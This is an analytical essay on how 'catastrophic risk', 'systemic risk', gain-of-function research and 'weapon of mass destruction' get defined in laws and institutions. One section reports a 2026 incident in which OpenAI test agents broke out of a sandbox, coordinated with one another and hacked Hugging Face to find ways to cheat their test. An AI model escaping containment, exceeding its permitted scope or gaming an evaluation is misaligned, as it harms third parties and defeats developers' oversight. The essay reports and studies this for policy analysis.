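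A definition limited strictly by cause can also sound perverse. One researcher who limits "AGI safety" to accidents admits that if an evil person deliberately used an AGI to kill everyone, this would be a success for safety under his definition. He defends the definition by comparing it to "nuclear weapons safety", which does not cover a deliberate, authorised launch. The comparison is good, but he evidently felt he had to explain it, and an official who read only the definition might be alarmed.

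These researchers could reliably change their own use of a term, but their authority gave them little influence over other people's. Bostrom introduced both "information hazard" and "existential risk" and defined them in print, yet people used each for only part of what he meant. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong but could not change how people used "infohazard". Others can appeal to an originator's definition, as defenders of the broad sense of "infohazard" did, but this works only when everyone accepts the same origin. Dai and Christiano disagreed about the origin of "alignment", with Dai citing Yudkowsky's page and Christiano citing MIRI's paper and his emails.

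A small community did manage better in the dispute over "memetic hazard", but the history of "alignment" is more discouraging. Although MIRI, Russell and Christiano were in direct contact, and Christiano discussed the word with MIRI staff by email, he later thought he had misunderstood the suggestion he was adopting. The person who recalled MIRI's part in introducing "alignment" said he had basically given up on a uniform meaning, and now only asked people to say whether they meant a machine's intentions or the outcome whenever the difference mattered.

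The confusion lasted even among specialists who cared about words and had read one another's definitions. Almost none of them were trying to mislead, so bad faith can't explain it. Each new term reduced one misunderstanding but introduced another, whereas the strongest version of the relabelling argument predicts that the same confusion would pass from each name to the next. When people heard "AI safety", they were unsure how severe a danger the speaker meant. With "alignment", they mistook good intentions for good results, and with "existential", they forgot the disasters that leave survivors. A reformer might still accept a new term if the misunderstanding it introduced did less harm than the one it reduced.

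## Narrow definitions in AI laws and institutions

Christiano could only ask his colleagues to adopt his meaning of "alignment", but a legislature can fine companies that disregard its definitions. Several legislatures have now defined the dangers of AI in order to regulate them. California, New York and Illinois use the term "catastrophic risk", and the European Union uses "systemic risk". Government institutes and AI companies have also changed their lists of dangers. These lists are usually not backed by statute, but the institutes and companies control what their own staff work on.

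### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The largest of these developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and all of them must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

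A company therefore needs to know exactly what "catastrophic risk" means. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

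- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

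California's law restricts the term by severity, as Dai did, but its threshold is far below extinction, since 51 serious injuries are enough. It also restricts the term by what the model does. It does not adopt Barnett's limit, because it covers both a terrorist who intends harm and builds a nerve-gas bomb with a model's help, and a model that escapes from its makers against everyone's wishes.

The second restriction has odd results. Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to clone voices and steals $2 billion in a day. The definition excludes this fraud because people directed it, nobody built a weapon and the model stayed under its user's control. The definition would cover the same fraud if the model had planned and run it by itself, although the victims would have lost just as much.

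Legislators adjusted these limits while drafting the bill. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version with a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. By September the number of people had fallen to 50, which widened the term. But the committee also recorded that some kinds of incident now had to involve actual harm to be reportable, which narrowed what companies would have to tell the state.

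New York's legislature first used a different term, "critical harm". The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, defined this as harm to 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's, and legislators won back a few stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 article and uses California's definition of "catastrophic risk".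 It also states that a fall in share value is not damage to property, so a company's stock losses alone would not count as a catastrophe.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same definition and thresholds when it passed its first chamber. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the three laws also define a critical safety incident identically. Latham & Watkins notes that only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

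| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

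California, New York and Illinois now share one definition, whereas the users of "infohazard" did not agree on one. The states agree because New York and Illinois copied the text from California, a large state that had already enacted it and where companies had begun to obey it. But the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect, so only California's definition has been applied to a real case.

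### The breach that fell below the threshold

OpenAI disclosed that case in July 2026. It had been testing how well some of its models could hack, in an environment with no internet access. According to Diario TI, the models found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out on its own.

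Many people would say SB 53 was meant for this kind of event. To see whether OpenAI had to report it, we can check it against the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | The breach |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (its trained numbers), causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | A cyberattack, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
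| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three are easy to apply. If the attack had shut down a hospital's computers and injured one patient, the third would have applied even without 50 more victims. If the agents had caused $400 million of damage in each of three unrelated incidents, the second would not have applied, because the $1 billion of damage must come from a single incident.

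The fourth has no number in it and is much harder to apply. The statute exempts deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is less clear that the agents deceived anyone. A burglar who picks a lock hasn't lied to the householder, though one who also makes the alarm show that all is well has done something close to lying. Lawyers could then argue over whether the breach showed that catastrophe had become materially more likely, or only that OpenAI had configured a server badly.

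Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. But the Institute for Law & AI thinks whether it did is "far from clear". Both readings are possible, which roughly fits Hart's account of a settled core and an unsettled edge. The numbers settled the core, and the doubt came from the words "deceptive" and "materially".

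The institution therefore kept to the narrow definition, despite strong pressure to count such an alarming event. It is less clear whether this was a success. The state had set up a reporting system to hear of such events early, but it learned of this one from OpenAI's public announcement. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader 2024 bill, told Pho that the gap was a mistake. The Institute for Law & AI argues that watching real incidents helps to settle disagreements about how dangerous the technology is. If so, when most kinds of incident become reportable only after somebody has been hurt or enormous damage has been done, much of that evidence will arrive too late to prevent the harm.

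The problem lies more in how SB 53 defines an incident than in how it defines catastrophic risk. A risk can exist without any harm, since agents that can break into one company unsupervised might one day do $1 billion of damage. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight while they use it internally, so OpenAI had to plan for something like the breach but, on Snow's reading, did not have to report it.

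### What people say the law says

Public descriptions of the law have followed its definition only loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide for specialists, lists 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, help with weapons, unsupervised crime and escape from control as four separate ways for a risk to be catastrophic. The statute requires the casualties or the damage together with one of the other three. Under the guide's version, any escape from control would be a catastrophic risk, even if it caused no harm. Fortune (2026) gave the threshold as 50 deaths, omitting serious injuries, which makes the term seem narrower than it is. Both publications had access to the definition and no obvious reason to distort it.

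These slips did not harm enforcement, because Snow applied the statute rather than a summary of it. But his answer would have puzzled a reader of the guide. The officials and the public meant different things by the same term, as Barnett and Dai had.

After the breach, Common Dreams quoted an expert who said that "catastrophic risk from AI is a real and present danger to us all". The state soon found that the event fell short of the threshold, but that does not make the quote a misuse of the term. The expert was talking about what might happen next, and Snow about whether OpenAI had to file a report, so they did not contradict each other.

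### Changing the text

People who wanted the breach to count mostly proposed new wording instead of stretching the existing words. In a statement of 22 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers watch models in training or testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a surprising reversal, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it the same way. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor asked him to harmonise state rules with federal and international ones but did not name SB 53. OpenAI's proposed test describes the breach almost exactly and requires no casualties or minimum loss.

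Governor Gavin Newsom went further, ordering state agencies in September to recommend changes. His administration published the recommendations in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting, and power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the deadline for reporting serious incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

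One proposal would change when the state can act. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of it. Loss of control would therefore be enough by itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide wrongly said this was already true under SB 53.

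The recommendations are not law, and UA.News reports that they need the legislature's approval. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says that Californian bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so a bill passed in 2027 might not apply until 2028. Moses also expects federal resistance to any binding standard, since a Justice Department task force already targets California's AI laws.

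From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so that the law keeps up with the technology. These three definitions determine which companies the law covers. The requirement does not include "catastrophic risk", so someone would have to introduce a bill to change the number 50 in that definition.

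The clearest advantage of defining a term in a statute is that people can see when the definition changes. Nobody can say in which month "AI risk" began to include car crashes, or who decided it. If California lowers its threshold, there will be a date, a text and a vote, and companies will be able to compare the old wording with the new. A slippery slope is still possible, because one frightening incident may produce an amendment that makes the next amendment easier to pass, but people who object can at least see each change and vote against it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says that SB 53 will not and should not be the last chapter.

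### Chatbots and dismissals

SB 53 does not cover the case of a child who harms himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. One death is too few to meet the law's threshold, and the chatbot may not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. If a narrow definition caused legislators to forget the dangers it excludes, they would likely have neglected this one.

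California has also passed laws on other harms from AI. On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes "Adam's Law" on companion chatbots, systems that can maintain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Companies that let children use these chatbots must assess the risks beforehand, prepare for users who mention suicide, and by default limit a child to an hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. On 30 September, he signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains that employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker under the act.

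Neither law is a case of relabelling, since nobody seems to confuse the subject of Adam's Law with nuclear weapons. Having separate laws is closer to using separate names, as Yudkowsky asked. These laws also cover some of what SB 53 leaves out, which is necessary for Albergotti's comparison with OSHA to hold. We can't infer that SB 53's narrowness helped, because California already had a law on companion chatbots and might have strengthened it anyway.

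The separate laws raise their own disputes over definitions. The "companion chatbot" law excludes customer-service and video-game bots, among others, but somebody will eventually build a customer-service bot that children treat as a friend. California's chamber of commerce opposed SB 947 partly because of its "overly broad definitions". Dividing a large subject into smaller ones gives drafters more definitions to defend, though each is narrower.

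California also still uses the broad phrase. In the Governor's November announcement, the heading "Getting ahead of AI risk" covers both emergency shutdowns and a registry of auditors who check AI systems against state law in general. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* defines the auditors' work just as broadly. An official in the state government can therefore use "catastrophic risk" to mean 50 casualties and "AI risk" to mean almost any breach of the law, without misleading anyone as long as the two phrases are kept separate.

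### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the Union's market. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and it must be able to spread widely. The definition sets no casualty threshold, and the only numerical threshold is for computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

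"Society as a whole" could include almost anything, so companies needed to know which risks to look for. The Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which companies may sign and use to show they comply with the Act. The list of risks that every signatory had to assess changed between the first draft in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025.

| Risk | First draft | Final text |
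|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Listed, with large-scale disinformation | Listed as "harmful manipulation" |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed | A capability to consider, not a risk in itself |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | An example of a further risk that a company might identify |

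The last row was the most disputed. The third draft, in March 2025, had already moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose whether to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, told the Commission that making such assessments voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also objected. Meta refused to sign the final Code, saying that it went beyond what the Act required.

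The final text made a concession to the objectors by requiring signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four on the compulsory list. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health. But a company can conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model and assess it no further. It has no such choice about cyberattacks, where it can only argue about how well it did the assessment.

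The legal term did not change at all during this. "Fundamental rights" remained in the Act's definition while discrimination left the Code's compulsory list, so "systemic risk" is now broad in the statute and fairly narrow in the document that engineers are likely to have open. Someone who reads only the Act will overestimate what companies check. Researchers have not taken the Code's list as the meaning of the term either, and the 2024 taxonomy of systemic risks has headings for democracy, the economy and the environment. (The term itself comes from banking, where it has an older meaning.)

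The EU still regulates discrimination by AI systems. The AI Act classifies software that selects job applicants as "high-risk", a separate category with its own duties, and ordinary equality law also applies. However, the high-risk duties fall mainly on whoever supplies or uses the hiring system, so if one general model passes a bias to many such systems, there may be no one with primary responsibility for it.

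The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. It is too early to judge whether the Commission will act only on the four listed risks or also rely on the Act's broader wording when a company ignores something the Code made optional.

### Two institutes without "safety"

Britain announced in February 2025 that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The exclusion of bias and freedom of speech is the most explicit in any of these cases. It reversed an earlier policy, since the institute had once treated systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

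The new name fits Yudkowsky's meaning of "safety" no better than the old one did. It covers fraud but not bias, though neither threatens extinction. The dangers it covers are all ones that police and intelligence agencies already work on.

The institute appears to have kept to its stated exclusion. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which fits either name. But some of its other work has little to do with weapons. It helped to run a study of political persuasion by chatbots, published in *Science* in December 2025, with almost 77,000 participants. The same month, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a British survey in which about a third of people had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Neither project is about bias, but a visitor to the institute in 2023 would probably have classed both as "society" rather than "security". Researchers who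 look for a security aspect can find one in most topics. The institute can include these two because people may use persuasive AI to interfere in elections, and because dependence on a machine could leave users open to manipulation.

In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on the dangers of foreign AI systems. This definition excludes risks that cannot be demonstrated, whereas Britain excluded particular subjects. It could rule out human extinction, the danger that most worried LessWrong users, because nobody can demonstrate that risk before it happens.

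Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to scientists who worked with the American institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", but asked them to reduce "ideological bias". "Bias" had referred to software treating groups of people unequally, and now referred to an unwelcome political slant. That September the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Most of it dealt with performance and security, but it also reported that the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Critics of the old institute might have called an interest in what chatbots say about politics a step towards censorship, but the evaluation treated it as a matter of national security because it involved foreign influence.

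This is closer to relabelling than anything in California. The concern with what AI systems say returned under a new description, which also determined whose speech the centre would examine. A better definition of "security" would hardly have prevented this, because the ministers who chose the new names were free to interpret them, and no court would have held them to the wording of a press release.

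Governments can change the terms their own institutions use, but journalists did not adopt either government's wording. In 2026, Engadget, The Next Web and Pho all still wrote about California's "AI safety" law, and the governor called it an AI safety framework.

### Persuasion on company lists

Companies decide for themselves which dangers their safety frameworks cover. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. A revision in April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through other measures, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

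Under the revision's rule, a danger belonged on the list only if, among other things, it could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than California's. Persuasion fits it badly, because a chatbot that nudges ten million voters does a little harm to each without killing anyone. The rule was clear and OpenAI applied it, but OpenAI also wrote the rule at the same time as it removed persuasion from the list, so an outsider can't tell which decision came first.

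In September 2025 Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. Two leading companies thus reached opposite conclusions about much the same danger within six months, which suggests that the industry has no settled meaning for "severe".

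Although OpenAI removed the subject from its Preparedness Framework, it signed the European Code, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". In October 2025, after public alarm about chatbots and mental health, it also said that it would routinely test future models for emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend on a chatbot at the expense of other people. Readers who followed only the Preparedness Framework would have thought that the company had lost interest in the subject.

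These documents used to be non-binding, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company's definitions now have legal consequences in California. The first dispute came within weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied the accusation. The dispute was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework, which the company could rewrite, rather than about the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

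SB 53 puts some limits on how a large developer can rewrite its framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may set its own thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous, but it can't leave out a risk that the statute defines as catastrophic, and persuasion by itself isn't one. A company could therefore remove persuasion from its framework without breaking California law, as long as it explained why, but it would still have to assess that risk in Europe.

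## Risk terms redefined in other fields

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" took effect only in January 2026, too recently to show how long such a definition lasts. Officials have been trying to define other alarming terms for much longer. A United Nations commission defined "weapon of mass destruction" in 1948. American officials have spent twelve years trying to define which "gain-of-function research" worries them, and the British government abandoned the term "fake news" in 2018.

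### The worrying part of gain-of-function research

Biologists say that an organism has gained a function when a genetic change gives it a new or stronger ability. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that such changes often happen naturally and that scientists can also induce them. A bacterium altered in a laboratory to digest spilled oil has gained a function, but it causes no alarm. The phrase entered politics in 2011, when people applied it to two H5N1 bird flu projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Critics feared that a deadly virus might escape or that the published results might help someone do harm.

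In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The notice from the U.S. Government (2014) describes gain-of-function studies as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease, which already excludes the oil-eating bacterium. The pause was much narrower, applying only to projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Yet in November, in answers to common questions, the U.S. Government defined gain of function as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". Officials had used the phrase in three senses, but only the narrowest determined which projects lost funding. NIH identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, asked the researchers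 to check, and settled doubtful cases one at a time.

In a draft report, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2016), then added a qualifier to the term. It found that only a small subset of these studies carried serious risks, and called that subset "gain-of-function research of concern". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) left the disputed phrase out of its definitions altogether. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covers "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Such a pathogen must be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill, and it must come from work that increased its transmissibility or virulence. A virus that spreads easily but causes only mild illness is not covered, however much a laboratory has altered it. HHS also excluded pathogens found in nature,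 surveillance, and vaccine development.

These definitions affected how researchers could spend grant money. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, describes two projects, funded since 2013, whose researchers had to spend their grants on other work during the pause. In 2018 the funding agency sent both projects to HHS for review under the new framework, and the reviewers approved them with changes.

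| Year | Name for the restricted part | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Gain-of-function research on three viruses | Making influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| 2016 | "Gain-of-function research of concern" | A small subset with potentially significant risks |
| 2017 | "Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious illness |
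| 2024 | "Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" | Much the same, but "moderate" disease could be enough |
| 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Any of seven outcomes, if society could suffer significantly |
| 2026 | The same, plus a "potential" category | The same outcomes, divided by how likely they are |

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), brought back the old phrase "gain-of-function research" and added the word "dangerous". It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, could have "significant societal consequences", and seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, such as changing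 which species the agent can infect.

In 2017, HHS listed nearly the same seven outcomes to show reviewers when to take extra care over a proposal that had already met the pandemic test. The 2025 order made the outcomes part of the definition and dropped the pandemic test. It also dropped a qualification from the 2017 list, which had included disrupting immunity only where there was no "clinical or agricultural justification". Because the two lists are almost identical, a reader comparing them could easily miss how much more the 2025 order covers.

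### A ban with a grey zone

Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for research that met the new definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The full policy was due within 120 days of the order but took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that it is due to take effect in mid-November.

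The policy bans federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could do significant harm to society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one could apply to any biological agent. Work that might lead to the same outcomes falls into a second category, "potential" dangerous research, and can still receive money if an independent body approves it. The definition gives no number for "substantial", so a researcher who puts the chance of a forbidden outcome at one in fifty has to guess whether that qualifies.

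In an article republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy might turn out either too lax or too severe. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Most of that work would have been hard to describe as a pandemic threat under the 2017 test.

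Simon Wain-Hobson, who also favours tighter control, welcomed the grey zone. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he called the review of doubtful cases excellent because no set of lists can cover everything that biologists might do. His argument applies Waismann's point about open texture. But the same flexibility makes it hard for a laboratory to know in advance what it may do, and helping laboratories know this was one of the reasons for having a definition.

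Public accounts of the policy soon dropped the word "dangerous". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced an explicit prohibition on "dangerous gain-of-function research". VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, an editorial from the government's own broadcaster, used the same phrase in its text but left "dangerous" out of its headline. The headline is false in the biologists' sense, since the government still funds much work that gives organisms new abilities. Fleetwood, a critic of the policy, drew the opposite conclusion in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, arguing that taxpayers would keep paying for gain-of-function experiments under the "potential" label. He was right that the policy allows some of them, but he treated permission as a promise of funding.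 By his own account, the independent body reviews each project to make sure it does not meet the definition of the banned research.

### Two answers to one question

The best-known dispute over the term "gain-of-function research" is about whether NIH funded such research in Wuhan. NIH gave a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation, which used some of the money for work with a Wuhan laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. In one experiment, researchers altered a bat virus and found that the result could infect human cells.

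Under the broad definition that the government published in November 2014, a critic could plausibly say that NIH had funded gain-of-function research, because the researchers had modified a virus and were studying what it could do. NIH concluded that the work did not qualify under the rules that governed funding. Anthony Fauci, who then led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied that it had funded such research, and Republican senators accused him of lying. According to CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026), the term covers both general research and especially risky experiments, and Fauci has stressed that he meant the risky kind.

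A listener who knew only the general meaning would have thought his denial covered more than it did. Replacing the phrase with a description would have prevented that misunderstanding, but it would not have settled the whole dispute. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered the experiment even under the government's definition. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not made it more transmissible. The two sides disagreed about biology and about what the researchers could have expected. Defining gain of function also would not settle whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

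News reports can blur what Fauci is accused of. Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026) says that Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying about whether NIH had funded "virus research" in Wuhan, which Fauci denies. CityNews says the accusation concerned gain-of-function research. The difference matters because NIH money did reach the Wuhan laboratory, and the dispute is about what kind of research it supported. At the hearing in July 2026, twelve years after the first official attempt to define gain-of-function research, Fauci refused to answer more than 100 questions. CBS News' *What Fauci has said about COVID origins and gain-of-function research* links the contempt vote that followed to years of tension over the origins of the virus and gain-of-function research.

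So officials could tell from the regulatory definition which grants to stop, but the public did not adopt it, and people who used it in public were easily misunderstood. A better definition would not have solved this. The Congressional Research Service warns Congress that a broad definition could stop harmless research, while a narrow one might have little effect and might let researchers continue work that falls just outside it. Each new official name made the rules more exact for those who read them but gave everyone else another term to learn, and the Service warns that the growing number of names may confuse people.

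### How a pressure cooker became a weapon of mass destruction

In 1948, the United Nations defined "weapon of mass destruction" to establish which weapons its Commission for Conventional Armaments could leave to others. The definition lists atomic explosives, weapons using radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also includes a test of severity, which covers any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. It leaves out ordinary bombs, which were the commission's responsibility.

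The US Congress adopted a broader definition in 1994, when it made using a weapon of mass destruction a federal crime. The law included any "destructive device", a category from firearms law that covers bombs, grenades and mines. When two brothers set off home-made pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people and injuring hundreds, prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction. The charge fit the statute, but the bombs would not have met the 1948 definition because they were far less destructive than an atomic explosion.

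Legislators understood the older definition of "weapon of mass destruction", but they wanted a serious crime to cover serious bombings and wrote a broader definition that did so. Their wording shows how little a published narrow definition restrains people who have the power to publish another. The broader definition was used mostly in court. It included grenades, but during the argument over Iraq in 2002 and 2003, a politician would have been ridiculed for saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because its army had grenades.

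Other parts of the government kept using narrower meanings. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, quotes a military definition limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". An army officer and a federal prosecutor could therefore disagree about whether a pressure-cooker bomb was a weapon of mass destruction, and both be right under their own definitions. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, counted more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five. He found that even the Defense Department had adopted definitions that contradicted one another. These differences can cause trouble when officials from several agencies have to plan for the same attack, as they often do. The count may still overstate the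 problem, because people can use different definitions for different documents.

### Fentanyl

On 15 December 2025, the White House extended the label "weapon of mass destruction" to illicit fentanyl. Its order, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), calls illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and says that two milligrams can kill and that hundreds of thousands of Americans have died of overdoses. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* notes that the designation also covers the main chemicals traffickers use to make the drug.

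One of the order's arguments would fit the 1948 definition. *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Beck, 2025) reports the order's warning that an enemy could use fentanyl in a "concentrated, large-scale terror attack". A device that spread the drug over a crowd would be a lethal chemical weapon, which the 1948 definition already covers. The order also cites overdose deaths, but dealers generally don't intend to kill their customers, so it is hard to call the fentanyl they sell a weapon. Congress had already widened the term by dropping the requirement of mass destruction, so that a bomb that kills one person counts, whereas the order dropped the requirement of a weapon and relied on the number of deaths.

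Stevenson's account of persuasive definitions explains the label's appeal, because it still alarms people when someone applies it to something new. The label may also bring resources. The order tells the defense secretary and the attorney general to consider whether the threat justifies military help for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that this could lead to militarised policing and abusive military action. Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* claims that federal agencies had promoted the idea for at least seven years to draw on money meant for countering such weapons.

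The order's practical effect is less certain. An expert told PolitiFact that it might help rally support for military action but hardly seemed necessary, because presidents had long claimed broad powers to use the armed forces. The order also cannot amend the criminal code, so a prosecutor who wanted to charge a dealer with using a weapon of mass destruction would still have to meet the terms of the statute Congress enacted.

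### Scholars define "fake news" and a president uses it

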